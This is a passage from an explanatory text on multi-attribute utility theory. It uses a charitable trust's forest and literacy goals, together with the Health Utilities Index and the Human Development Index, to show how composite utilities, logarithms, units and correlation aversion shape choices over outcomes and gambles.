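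When d is 0, the director can compare two projects one component at a time. If one project has at least as high an expected u₁ and at least as high an expected u₂, it is at least as good overall. Ha and Haddawy give an example where this fails because the composite is u₁ times u₂. One plan is equally likely to give the best amount of the first component (utility 1) and the worst of the second (utility 0), or the reverse. Its expected component utilities are both ½, and its overall expected utility is 0. The other plan gives each of those outcomes with probability ¼, and an outcome that scores ⅓ on both components with probability ½. Its expected component utilities are lower, at 5/12 each, but its overall expected utility is higher, at 1/18. Ha and Haddawy also prove that comparing component by component works for any multilinear composite if the components are statistically independent in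 both plans.

### Three or more components

With more components, the form depends on how much independence holds. If each component is utility independent of all the others, the composite is multilinear, with one constant for each component and one for each product of different components. For forest, literacy and clinics, there are seven constants: three for the components alone, three for the pairs and one for all three together. For eight components, there are 255.

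Mutual utility independence cuts this down. It requires every group of components, and not just every single one, to be utility independent of the rest. For the trust, this means that preferences among lotteries over forest and literacy together must not depend on the number of clinics. The composite is then either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

1 + kU = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂)…(1 + k·kₙuₙ).

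Each kᵢ is the score of the outcome that has component i at its best and everything else at its worst. The scaling constant k does not need a question of its own. Since the outcome with everything at its best must score 1, k has to satisfy

1 + k = (1 + k·k₁)(1 + k·k₂)…(1 + k·kₙ).

If the kᵢ add up to 1, then k is 0 and the composite is the plain sum k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ. With two components, k₁ is b, k₂ is c, and k is d/(bc).

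For example, suppose each of the trust's three causes scores 0.2 when it alone is at its best. Then k is about 2.81, and two causes at their best score 0.51 together. The scores rise from 0.2 to 0.51 to 1, so each success makes the next one worth more. If each cause scores 0.5 alone, k is about −0.76, two causes together score 0.81, and each success makes the next one worth less. Torrance, Boyle and Horwood (1982), in *Application of Multi-Attribute Utility Theory to Measure Social Preferences for Health States*, describe components as complements when k is positive and as substitutes when it is negative. A negative k also implies correlation aversion, a preference for coin flips that pair a high amount of one thing with a low amount of another.

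Checking every group would be laborious, since eight components form 254 groups that leave out at least one. A theorem in Keeney and Raiffa's book reduces the work when there are at least three components. The analyst picks one component, say forest. If each pair of forest and one other component is preferentially independent of the rest, and forest alone is utility independent of the rest, then the components are mutually utility independent. For eight components, this takes seven checks on sure trade-offs and one on gambles.

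Xie, Wu and Zou (2026), in *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*, attribute the wide use of the additive and multiplicative forms to their tractability and simplicity, but these qualities are not evidence that either form fits a particular agent's preferences.

### Fixing the constants

Suppose the director has passed the tests for utility independence in both directions, over ranges from 1 to 9. She values the forest flip at 3 square kilometres, so u₁(3) is ½. She values a flip between 100 and 900 adults at 400, so u₂(4) is also ½. Three questions then fix the constants. Each asks for the chance of (9, 9), with (1, 1) otherwise, that would be exactly as good as something else:

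- As good as (9, 1) for sure? She answers 0.5, so b is 0.5.
- As good as (1, 9) for sure? She answers 0.3, so c is 0.3.
- As good as a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9)? She answers 0.4. The flip's expected utility is half of b + c, which is half of 1 − d, so d is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The constants add up to 1, as they should. Any two of the answers determine the third, but asking all three questions checks that her answers are consistent. If she had answered 0.5 to the last question, d would have been 0 and the constants would have added up to only 0.8, so she would have had to reconsider at least one answer.

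Her composite is therefore 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂. The outcome (3, 4), with 3 square kilometres of forest and 400 literate adults, scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45. We can ask her directly what chance of (9, 9) would be as good as (3, 4). An answer near 0.45 supports the formula. If she says 0.6, either she answered one of the earlier questions carelessly or the independence conditions don't hold in the middle of the range.

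Ha and Haddawy also describe a question that involves no gamble: starting with both components at their worst, how much improvement in literacy would be as good as a given improvement in forest? For this director, raising forest from 1 to 3 adds 0.25, so literacy must improve until u₂ is 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. Her answer would determine the ratio of b to c but not d, because the interaction term is 0 whenever either component is at its worst.

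### The Health Utilities Index

Researchers use the Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a composite built in this way, to measure health-related quality of life. It has eight components: vision, hearing, speech, ambulation (the ability to walk), dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, with level 1 the best. Combinations of these levels define 972,000 states of health, far too many to ask about one by one (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020, *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*).

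SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025) gives the scoring formula, in which each m is a multiplier for the person's level on one component:

u = 1.371 × (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈) − 0.371

Perfect health has a multiplier of 1 for every component and scores 1. Being dead scores 0 and the worst state scores −0.36, so some states score lower than death.

Suppose someone has vision at level 2, hearing at level 3, ambulation at level 3 and everything else at level 1. Mehmet Kocak and colleagues list the multipliers in *A SAS macro to compute HUI summary and utility scores* (2019), and they checked their program against the test data in the index's manual. The multipliers for vision, hearing and ambulation are 0.98, 0.89 and 0.86, and the others are 1. Their product is 0.75, so the score is 1.371 × 0.75 − 0.371, or about 0.66. As a VNM utility, this means living in that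 state is as good as a gamble with a 66% chance of perfect health and a 34% chance of death.

The multipliers already contain the component utilities and the scaling constants. On a scale from 0 to 1, vision at level 3 has a component utility of 0.73, a loss of 0.27 from the best level. The multiplier for the worst vision is 0.61, a loss of 0.39. The product of the two losses is 0.1053, and subtracting it from 1 gives the published level 3 multiplier of 0.89, after rounding. Each multiplier is therefore one bracket of the multiplicative form, written in terms of losses of health.

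The interaction is large. Someone with either the worst level of vision or the worst level of hearing, and no other problem, scores 0.47. If the losses added up, a person with both would score about −0.07, slightly worse than dead, but the formula gives 0.14. It therefore ranks a coin flip between perfect health and having both impairments, with an expected utility of 0.57, above having exactly one of them for sure, at 0.47. Additive independence would make these two options equally good, so the coin flip's higher utility means that vision and hearing are complements in this composite.

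Feeny, Furlong and Torrance worked with colleagues to develop the original function from a survey in Hamilton, Ontario. In *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states* (2018), they explain that respondents imagined living in each state for the rest of their lives. To keep everything outside the eight components fixed, interviewers told respondents to assume that their home, income, friends and family would stay the same. Respondents placed states on a scale like a thermometer, then valued some of them using tickets like the director's, which gave a chance of perfect health and otherwise the worst state or death.

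Noto and colleagues repeated the exercise in Japan and published the scaling constants. They worked with losses, so each constant is the loss from having one component at its worst and the rest at their best, as a share of the loss from having all eight at their worst. The constants range from 0.46 for hearing to 0.63 for cognition and add up to 4.50, whereas an additive function would need them to add up to 1. The Japanese and Canadian functions have the same form but different multipliers, so the person in the example above scores 0.72 with the Japanese multipliers and 0.66 with the Canadian ones.

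In *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002), Feeny's group compared scores from the Canadian formula with directly measured utilities for 73 states and found an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The Japanese figure was 0.74, for 53 states. These are good results for a formula that has to cover nearly a million states, but they concern group averages, and respondents disagreed about what mattered. In the Hamilton survey, 49% of respondents said pain was particularly important to their answers, and 7% said the same of speech.

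Agreement of this kind also tests the independence conditions only indirectly. Torrance and colleagues acknowledged this in their study of four components, a forerunner of the index. They considered the usual tests too slow for a survey of the general public, so they assumed mutual utility independence and checked the resulting function against a few extra states. A direct test would repeat a gamble about hearing with the same people, changing the level of vision each time.

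### Common errors

Some analysts ask people only about trade-offs that involve no risk, then treat the resulting scale as a VNM utility. Torrance and colleagues avoided gambles because the public finds them difficult. Their respondents rated the levels of each component on a thermometer, and the researchers converted the ratings to utilities using a curve from earlier work, in which the loss of utility is the loss on the thermometer raised to the power 1.6. A level halfway down the thermometer therefore gets a utility of 0.67 instead of 0.5. The researchers acknowledged that they had assumed these respondents' attitude to uncertainty rather than measured it. Skipping the conversion requires the stronger assumption that utility equals the thermometer rating.

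Another mistake is to set weights without stating the ranges of the amounts. Suppose the director's composite is ln x + ln y. Over ranges from 1 to 9, the weights on u₁ and u₂ are ½ each. If the trust learns that it can protect at most 3 square kilometres, the range for forest shrinks to 1 to 3, and the weights become ⅓ for forest and ⅔ for literacy, although her preferences haven't changed. An analyst who keeps the equal weights is in effect using 2 ln x + ln y. That composite ranks (3, 1) and (1, 9) as equally good, but the director strongly prefers (1, 9).

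For the same reason, saying that forest and literacy are equally important means little. A clearer question is whether she would rather raise forest from 1 to 9 or literacy from 1 to 9. The ranges also affect the size of d, but not its sign. For the product xy, d is 0.8 when both amounts run from 1 to 9 and 0.5 when both run from 1 to 3.

Components as different as forest and literacy may still not be additively independent. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013) gives an example with health and wealth, which are also very different goods. Being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. Each is utility independent of the other, but a coin flip between both and neither is worth 2.5, while a coin flip between health alone and wealth alone is worth 1.5. The two would be additively independent only if having both were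 worth 3. The director's components could interact in the opposite direction, even if forests have no effect on reading. If she most dreads a year in which the trust fails at both, she will prefer the coin flip that guarantees one success, and d will be negative.

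## What logarithms change when outcomes are certain

If the director knows exactly what each project will achieve, she only needs to rank the outcomes. Four composites show how a logarithm affects such a ranking.

| Outcome | x + y | ln(x + y) | xy | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 10 | 2.30 | 9 | 2.20 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 2.08 | 16 | 2.77 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 2.30 | 25 | 3.22 |

The composites x + y and ln(x + y) always agree on sure outcomes, because logarithms preserve order. Both rank (1, 9) equal to (5, 5) and above (4, 4). The product xy and the sum of logs ln x + ln y also agree with each other, and both rank (1, 9) last. Economists call functions of the form xᵃyᵇ, with positive exponents, Cobb-Douglas functions. *Risk Invariance and Ordinally Additive Utility Functions* (Willig, 1977) uses the terms "ordinally linear" and "ordinally Cobb-Douglas" for VNM utilities that rank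 sure outcomes in these two ways, whatever they imply about gambles.

The two rankings differ in the rate at which the director would trade one component for the other. Under x + y, a square kilometre is always worth 100 literate adults. Under xy, the rate for small changes is y/x, so it depends on what she already has. At (1, 9) she would give up teaching about nine adults to protect one more hectare (0.01 square kilometres). At (9, 1) she would give up about nine hectares to teach one more adult.

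### Dividing a budget

Suppose the trust has 12 units of money, a square kilometre of forest costs 1 unit, and teaching a hundred adults costs 2. The director can afford any pair with x + 2y = 12.

If her composite is x + y, a unit of money adds 1 when she spends it on forest and ½ when she spends it on literacy. She therefore buys only forest and ends up with (12, 0). The composite ln(x + y) leads to the same purchase.

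If her composite is ln x + ln y, a little more money adds utility at the rate 1/x when spent on forest and 1/(2y) when spent on literacy. She should move money to whichever has the higher rate until the two rates are equal, which happens when x = 2y. She spends x on forest and 2y on literacy, so she spends 6 on each and gets (6, 3). The product xy is 18 there, and no other affordable pair gives as much.

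Weights change how the director splits her money. With ln x + 2 ln y, the rates are 1/x and 2/(2y), which are equal when x = y. She buys (4, 4), spending a third of her money on forest and two thirds on literacy, in proportion to the weights. The textbook section *12.4 Examples* derives the general rule that an agent with the composite xᵅy¹⁻ᵅ and a budget of M spends αM on the first good and the rest on the second, whatever the prices.

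These constant shares are a strong assumption. If the price of teaching doubles to 4, the director with equal weights still spends 6 on it and teaches 150 adults instead of 300. If she would instead move money to forest, or take money from forest to protect the literacy programme, her composite is not a sum of logs, whatever the weights. With √x + √y, she would buy (8, 2) at the original prices and (9.6, 0.6) after the increase, so her spending on literacy would fall from 4 to 2.4. With x + y, she would spend nothing on literacy until the price of forest rose above 2, and then she would spend her whole budget on literacy. Asking the director how she would respond to a price change is therefore a good way to choose between these forms, and it involves no gambles.

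The director splits her money at (6, 3) because the less she has of one component, the more of the other she would give up to get it. She is not hedging, since the outcomes are certain. The product xy divides the budget in the same way, although it makes her neutral to risk in forest when literacy is fixed. With ln(x + y), she is averse to that risk but still spends everything on forest. So if we see the trust divide its budget between two causes, we learn something about its trade-offs but nothing about its attitude to risk.

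### Units of measurement

The choice of (12, 0) depended on counting adults in hundreds. If the trust counts them one by one and adds that number to the area of forest, its composite becomes x + 100y, where y is still in hundreds. A unit of money then adds 1 if spent on forest and 50 if spent on literacy, so the director buys (0, 6). She now abandons the forests instead of literacy, although the forests, the adults and the prices are the same as before.

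Changing the unit of y doesn't affect how a sum of logs ranks outcomes. If the new unit multiplies y by 100, every outcome gains the same constant, because ln(100y) is ln y + 4.61. The product xy becomes 100 times as large for every outcome, which also preserves the order. This still holds when the components have weights. The composite ln x + 2 ln y is the logarithm of xy², so the weights are exponents. If x is forest and y is literacy, raising literacy by 1% is worth about as much as raising forest by 2%, whatever units are used.

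The converse also holds if all amounts are positive, more of any component is better, and small changes in the amounts never make the ranking jump. Under these conditions, a ranking that must stay the same when the unit of each component is changed separately has to be Cobb-Douglas. For two components, this means that a weighted sum of logs represents it. The result comes from Weymark and Tsui (1997), *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, which studied ways of ranking societies by their members' utilities, but the mathematics applies equally to the components of one agent's concerns.

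A director's values should not depend on whether she thinks in hectares or square kilometres, but this does not require logarithms. A composite can use a formula written for particular units without making her values depend on them. *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty* (Sakamoto, 2021) gives an example with incomes in dollars and yen, at 100 yen to the dollar. A curved function g of income in dollars becomes g(0.01u) when the incomes u are in yen, and the ranking of societies is the same in both currencies. It would be a mistake to put yen into the formula meant for dollars.

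The same applies to x + y. If it describes the director's preferences when x is in square kilometres, then X/100 + y describes them when X is in hectares. She is claiming that a square kilometre is worth a hundred literate adults, which isn't visible when the sum is written without units. Logarithms make the conversion unnecessary, but they also imply constant spending shares. Avoiding a unit conversion is a poor reason to use them if that implication gets her trade-offs wrong.

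### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares countries using its Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income. Until 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three components (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). It now takes their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which ranks countries in the same order as an equally weighted sum of the components' logs.

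UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how each indicator becomes an index between 0 and 1:

index = (actual value − minimum)/(maximum − minimum).

For life expectancy, the minimum is 20 years and the maximum is 85. For income, UNDP applies the formula to the logarithm of income per person, on the grounds that each extra dollar does less to expand what people can do. Benin's indices for 2023 were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, slightly below their arithmetic mean of 0.525.

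The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means grows when a country's results are more uneven. In an example from UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015), one country has indices of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another has 0.5 on all three. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but the first country's geometric mean is only 0.36. UNDP chose the geometric mean partly because the old formula let a gain in one component offset an equal loss in another, however low the second already was. That choice is a judgement about trade-offs rather than risk, since the index involves no gambles.

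*Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists another advantage of the geometric mean, which is robustness to rescaling on ratio scales (scales with a fixed zero). In the Human Development Index, for example, changing the maximum for life expectancy multiplies every country's health index by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but changing the minimum moves the zero and can change the ranking.

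Suppose two countries have the same education index, but one has a life expectancy of 40 and an income index of 0.8, and the other has 60 and 0.4. If the minimum life expectancy is set at 20, they tie, because multiplying the years above the minimum by the income index gives the same result for both (20 × 0.8 = 40 × 0.4). Lowering the minimum to 15 puts the first country ahead, and raising it to 25 puts the second ahead. UNDP therefore tries to choose minimums that are natural zeros. It justifies 20 years by noting that no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century.

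Changing a maximum can affect the ranking through the education index, although UNDP's training material says it never does. The education index is the arithmetic mean of two indices, one for the schooling adults have had and one for the schooling children can expect. Changing the maximum for one changes its weight relative to the other, as changing the unit of one term does in any plain sum.

### Zero and negative amounts

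As the forest area x shrinks towards zero, ln x falls without limit, which can distort the ranking well before x reaches zero. Under the sum of logs, one hectare of forest and 90,000 literate adults, or (0.01, 900), is as good as 300 hectares and 300 literate adults, or (3, 3). A director who finds that absurd should not use the formula for such small areas.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one component at zero outweighs all the others. The sum of logs therefore ranks no forest and 100,000 literate adults below one hectare of forest and one literate adult. The product ranks them the same way, because multiplying by zero gives zero. Both also rank (0, 1) and (0, 9) equally. However, the product stays finite when a component is zero, which matters for gambles where that might happen.

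No other formula can avoid this without depending on the units. Weymark and Tsui showed that once amounts can be zero, no continuous ranking can both be unaffected by units and always place an outcome higher when it has more of a component. For example, the product ranks (0.09, 1) and (0.01, 9) as equal, and likewise (0.009, 1) and (0.001, 9). As the forests shrink further, the pairs approach (0, 1) and (0, 9), so a continuous ranking must treat those two as equal, even though the second has more of one component. Other exponents lead to the same result with different areas.

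Sometimes having none of one component makes the others worthless. A consumer with a Cobb-Douglas utility always buys some of each good, which makes sense if the goods are food and water. It makes less sense for the director, who might reasonably close a small forest programme if the money would pay to teach thousands of people.

Negative amounts have no logarithm, and the product can score two losses as highly as two gains. For example, (−2, −3) and (2, 3) both score 6. The usual way to avoid negative amounts is to measure totals instead of changes, as Bernoulli did with wealth.

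If the amounts have to be changes, a ranking that ignores units is not worth having. Suppose that (1, −1) means one more square kilometre than last year and 100 fewer literate adults. Changing the units multiplies each number by a positive factor and leaves (0, 0) as it is. So if (1, −1) is better than no change, then (0.001, −1,000) must be better too. The director would have to accept 100,000 fewer literate adults in return for a tenth of a hectare. If instead (−1, 1) is better than no change, literacy has the same absolute priority over forest. (Neither can be exactly as good as no change. If (1, −1) were, then (2, −½) would be as well, although it is better on both components.)

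The remaining possibility is that both are worse than no change. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, rules this out with a short argument:

- Losing some literacy and no forest, (0, −1), is worse than no change. By continuity, it is also worse than a small enough loss of forest alone, (−δ, 0).
- For the same reason, (−δ, 0) is worse than a small enough loss of literacy alone, (0, −ε).
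- But a change in the unit of literacy turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) alone. The first comparison therefore implies that (0, −ε) is worse than (−δ, 0), which contradicts the second.

So one component must have priority, and Nebel shows that it determines every comparison, not just those with (0, 0). A director who needs negative amounts and cares about both causes has to choose a composite tied to stated units.

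### Adding one before taking logarithms

The usual repair for zeros is to add one to each amount, which gives ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y). An empty component then contributes 0 instead of minus infinity. (Amounts of −1 or below still have no value.) To see what the repair does to the ranking, we can remove the logarithms and multiply out:

(1 + x)(1 + y) = 1 + x + y + xy.

The result is the product plus a plain sum. When both amounts are large, the product dominates, and the director behaves much as she would with a sum of logs. When both are small, the plain sum dominates, and she may put everything into one cause. With only 1 unit of money, for example, she would spend it all on forest.

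With the plain sum, the director's choice also depends on the units again. If she has 12 units of money and measures forest in square kilometres, she buys (6.5, 2.75). If she measures forest in hectares and still adds one, she buys about (7.0, 2.5), converted back to square kilometres.

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, explain this with a line of algebra. For forest in hectares,

ln(1 + 100x) = ln 100 + ln(0.01 + x).

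The ln 100 is only a constant, so using hectares amounts to adding 0.01 square kilometres instead of 1. This offset determines how much it matters to have any forest at all. The first square kilometre is worth as much as the next two if the offset is 1, and as much as the next 101 if it is 0.01.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate the effect of a policy on earnings or hours worked, since some people have none. Chen and Roth prove that if the policy changes how many people are at zero, the estimated effect can be any size, depending on the unit. This holds for every continuous, increasing function that is defined at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large amounts. They also repeated the analyses of ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used one such function, the inverse hyperbolic sine. Multiplying the outcome by 100, like converting dollars to cents, changed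 the estimate by more than 100% in five of the ten. In a study of job seekers by Carranza and colleagues, the estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

Official statistics use offsets too. UNDP publishes a version of its index that adjusts for inequality within each country, measured as 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean. Because some adults never went to school, UNDP first adds one year to everyone's schooling. For three people with 0, 5 and 10 years of schooling, the measure is then 0.33. If the records were in months and UNDP added one month instead, the measure would be 0.68.

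Chen and Roth recommend deciding explicitly how much a move away from zero is worth, which the director can do without considering gambles. We ask how much literacy she would give up to go from no forest to 1 square kilometre. Then, starting from the same level of literacy, we ask how large the forest would have to grow from 1 square kilometre to be worth the same sacrifice. If she says 5 square kilometres, the offset is ⅓, because going from ⅓ to 1⅓ and going from 1⅓ to 5⅓ both multiply the amount by four. In general, if she names t square kilometres, where t is more than 2, the offset is 1/(t − 2). The offset is an area, so ⅓ of a square kilometre becomes 33⅓ hectares if we change units, and her choices stay the same.

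### Bounded alternatives

The logarithm also has no upper limit, so enough forest can make up for any loss of literacy that leaves some literate adults. If the director thinks each cause can contribute only a limited amount, she might prefer x/(1 + x) + y/(1 + y), in which each term starts at 0 and approaches 1. If she starts from (9, 9), no amount of forest would then make up for a fall in literacy from 900 adults to 400.

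The next table compares this form with three others. Its last two columns give the purchases in square kilometres and hundreds of adults, even when the director puts hectares into the formula without converting them.

| Composite | Range of each term | Purchase, forest in km² | Purchase, forest in hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln y | no limits | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) | from 0, no upper limit | (6.5, 2.75) | (7.0, 2.5) |
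| √x + √y | from 0, no upper limit | (8, 2) | (11.9, 0.03) |
| x/(1 + x) + y/(1 + y) | between 0 and 1 | (5.2, 3.4) | (0.9, 5.5) |

The bounded form works at zero, but it is very sensitive to units. If forest is measured in hectares, a single square kilometre brings the forest term to 100/101, so more forest adds almost nothing and nearly all the money goes to literacy. With the square root, switching from square kilometres to hectares multiplies the forest term by ten, which shifts money towards forest instead.

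As with the offset, the solution is to replace the 1 in the formula with an explicit amount, k. In x/(k + x), k is the area at which forest contributes half of its maximum. The director can try to specify that area, and anyone who converts the data to hectares must also convert k.

The Human Development Index sets its upper limit more abruptly, because income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries exceeded that level in 2023. If two of them had the same results in health and education, the index would rank them equally, however much richer one was. The Health Utilities Index instead limits how far one bad result can lower a person's score. None of its multipliers is 0, so very poor sight lowers the score without cancelling everything else.

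## Working out what the composite implies about gambles

The product xy and the sum of logs rank all sure outcomes the same way but rank some gambles differently, so a composite has to be checked against gambles separately. Three coin flips show most of what matters. The first varies only the forest, the second varies which amounts occur together, and the third varies both amounts in proportion.

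### Three coin flips

The first step is to hold literacy at 400 adults and find the certainty equivalent of the flip between 1 and 9 square kilometres of forest. With ln(x + y), the two totals are 5 and 13, and their geometric mean is 8.06. Subtracting the 4 from literacy gives a certainty equivalent of 4.06 square kilometres. If the composite treats forest and literacy differently, or fails utility independence, this step needs repeating for literacy and at other fixed levels.

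The next step is the test for additive independence, which compares a coin flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1) with one between (9, 1) and (1, 9).

The last step is to find the sure pair (c, c) that is as good as the coin flip between (1, 1) and (9, 9). For √(xy), the flip has expected utility ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5, which is the utility of (5, 5). For xy, it has expected utility ½ × 1 + ½ × 81 = 41, which is the utility of (6.40, 6.40).

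| Composite | Forest flip with y = 4 (mean 5) | Preferred pairing | Sure pair as good as (1, 1) or (9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 5 | neither | (5, 5) |
| ln(x + y) | 4.06 | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | (3, 3) |
| xy | 5 | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | (6.40, 6.40) |
| √(xy) | 4 | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | (5, 5) |
| ln x + ln y | 3 | neither | (3, 3) |

The two logarithmic composites give the same answer in the last column and differ in the other two. A director with the sum of logs is the most averse to risk in forest, but she doesn't care how the amounts are paired. A director with the log of the sum is less averse to risk in forest, but she is correlation averse, so she prefers the flip in which a low amount of one thing comes with a high amount of the other.

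Suppose a drought would damage the forests and also keep adults away from classes. If the trust runs both programmes in one district, the outcome is (9, 9) or (1, 1). If it runs them in two districts, exactly one of which will have a drought, the outcome is (9, 1) or (1, 9). The log-of-the-sum director would give up 40% of both amounts, in either outcome, to use two districts. Her total would fall from 10 to 6, and she values a sure 6 as much as a coin flip between 18 and 2 in one district. A director who uses √(xy) would give up 40% of both amounts to keep the programmes together. The sum-of-logs director would give up nothing for either arrangement.

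The last column combines the effects in the other two. When both amounts rise and fall together, the director faces a forest risk, a literacy risk and a link between them. With √(xy), her aversion to each risk exactly offsets her liking for the link, so she values the gamble at its mean. With ln(x + y), the link makes the gamble even less attractive to her.

### The cross-derivative test

We can test for correlation aversion without trying out particular flips. The director prefers (9, 1) or (1, 9) exactly when

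u(9, 9) − u(1, 9) < u(9, 1) − u(1, 1).

The left side is her gain from raising forest from 1 to 9 when 900 adults can read, and the right side is her gain from the same increase when 100 can. The cross-derivative, ∂²u/∂x∂y, measures how the value of a little more forest changes as literacy rises. If it is negative everywhere, the left side is smaller for any pair of ranges, and the director is correlation averse. If it is positive everywhere, she prefers the flip that pairs high with high, and if it is zero everywhere, she is indifferent.

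| Composite | Cross-derivative |
|---|---|
| x + y | 0 |
| ln(x + y) | −1/(x + y)² |
| xy | 1 |
| √(xy) | 1/(4√(xy)) |
| ln x + ln y | 0 |

Escobar-Anel and Jiao (2023), in *Unraveling the Trade-off between Sustainability and Returns*, trace the condition to Bruno de Finetti in 1952 and Scott Richard in 1975. Richard called the negative case multivariate risk aversion. The name used here comes from Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny, who wrote about it in terms of correlation in 1980. In *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (2007), Louis Eeckhoudt, Béatrice Rey and Harris Schlesinger put the choice in terms of losses. If the trust could lose a reserve, a grant for its classes, or both, a correlation-averse director would rather toss a coin to decide which one it loses than toss a coin between losing both and losing neither.

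Richard's terminology can mislead, because he called an agent "risk neutral" when the cross-derivative is zero. By that definition the sum-of-logs director is risk neutral, although she values a forest flip with a mean of 5 at only 3. Kannai, Selden and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Neutrality Regions*, point out that this differs entirely from the usual notion, in which an agent finds a gamble exactly as good as its mean.

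The sign of the cross-derivative can also change with x and y. If the composite is xy/(10 + xy), which increases with the product but never exceeds 1, the cross-derivative is positive where xy is below 10 and negative where it is above. A director with this composite wants good results to come together while the trust is small, and apart once it is large. She prefers a coin flip between (2, 2) and (1, 1) to one between (2, 1) and (1, 2), but she prefers a flip between (9, 8) and (8, 9) to one between (9, 9) and (8, 8). A single flip between 1 and 9 would not reveal this change.

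A theorem by Jokung, which Xie and colleagues restate, extends the test to higher derivatives. One of these determines in which situation the director would rather bear a risk. Suppose a coin flip decides whether 100 or 900 adults can read, and in one of those two cases the trust must also exchange a sure 5 square kilometres of forest for a coin flip between 1 and 9. The director would rather face the forest flip when literacy is high if her utility is ln(x + y), but when literacy is low if it is √(xy), because the uncertain forest area is then multiplied by fewer literate adults. The sum-of-logs director is indifferent.

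### When both amounts are uncertain

The forest flip in the first step held literacy fixed, which projects seldom do. Xie and colleagues call an agent averse to one risk in the presence of another if she would always replace the first risk with its mean and leave the second unchanged. A composite that is concave in the first amount guarantees this aversion if the two risks are statistically independent, but may not if they are correlated.

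Suppose the log-of-the-sum director faces (1, 9) or (9, 1), and someone offers to replace the uncertain forest score with its mean of 5, so that she would face (5, 9) or (5, 1). She refuses because the forest risk offsets the literacy risk. Her total is now 10 in either case, but the offer would make it 14 or 6, which she values the same as a certain 9.17.

The √(xy) director also prefers to keep the forest risk when the two amounts move together. She values an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1) at 5, and replacing the forest amount with its mean would reduce this to 4.47. Both directors are averse to forest risk when literacy is fixed, but each sometimes prefers to keep it when literacy varies too.

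This can't happen with an additive composite that is concave in forest. For the sum-of-logs director, replacing the forest flip with 5 square kilometres adds ln 5 − ln 3, or 0.51, to expected utility, whatever happens to literacy. She is therefore averse to forest risk however it is correlated with literacy. But she can never value one programme as insurance for the other, so a trust that thinks of its causes that way should not use a sum of logs.

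### Concavity and correlation aversion

A second definition says that an agent is risk averse over several components if it never prefers a gamble to the gamble's mean, taken component by component. This holds exactly when the composite is concave in both amounts together. Escobar-Anel and Jiao attribute this definition to Kihlstrom and Mirman, and they choose a utility for investors that satisfies both this definition and Richard's condition. Their utility multiplies powers of three indices, one each for the market, "green" companies and "brown" companies, and every exponent is negative.

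The two conditions don't always go together. The composite √(xy) is concave, but its cross-derivative is positive. For the reverse case, suppose the director mainly wants at least one of her causes to succeed. Let p = (x − 1)/8 and q = (y − 1)/8, so each runs from 0 to 1, and let her composite be p + q − pq. The cross-derivative is negative, so she is correlation averse. But (9, 1) and (1, 9) each score 1, while their mean, (5, 5), scores 0.75. She prefers an even gamble between (9, 1) and (1, 9) to getting (5, 5) for certain, because the gamble guarantees one complete success.

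The product xy is neither concave nor convex. A director with this composite prefers a coin flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1) to a sure (5, 5), because the flip has an expected product of 41 and the sure outcome has a product of 25. She prefers the same sure outcome to a flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9), which has an expected product of 9. We can therefore call her "risk averse" or "risk loving" only if we specify which gambles we mean.

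### Which agents we can compare

Suppose one director's composite is x + y and another's is xy, and each can have either a sure (4, 4) or a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9). The first takes the flip, because its total is always 10 and the sure pair's is 8. The second refuses it, because its product is always 9 and the sure pair's is 16. They disagree about whether balanced outcomes are better than unbalanced ones, and would disagree in the same way if nothing were uncertain. Since (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good to both directors, neither faces any uncertainty about how good the result will be, so the refusal doesn't show that the second director is more averse to risk.

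When two agents rank sure outcomes differently, differences in their risk aversion get mixed up with differences in how readily they substitute one good for another, as Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso (2017) explain in *Bidimensional Risk Aversion*. Kihlstrom and Mirman avoided this problem in *Risk aversion with many commodities* (1974) by comparing only agents who rank sure outcomes alike. If two composites u and v rank sure outcomes in the same order, then v = f(u) for some increasing function f, and the agent with v is more risk averse than the agent with u if f is concave.

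This sorts the five composites into two groups:

- x + y, then ln(x + y)
- xy, then √(xy), then ln x + ln y

Within each group, each composite is a concave transformation of the ones before it and therefore more risk averse. In the second group, the value of the forest flip falls from 5 to 4 to 3, and that of the proportional flip falls from 6.40 to 5 to 3. The sequence can continue past the logarithm to −1/(xy), which ranks sure outcomes in the same order. The forest flip is then worth only 1.8, and the director is correlation averse.

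The effect of f on the cross-derivative explains why a logarithm leads to correlation aversion in one group and to indifference in the other:

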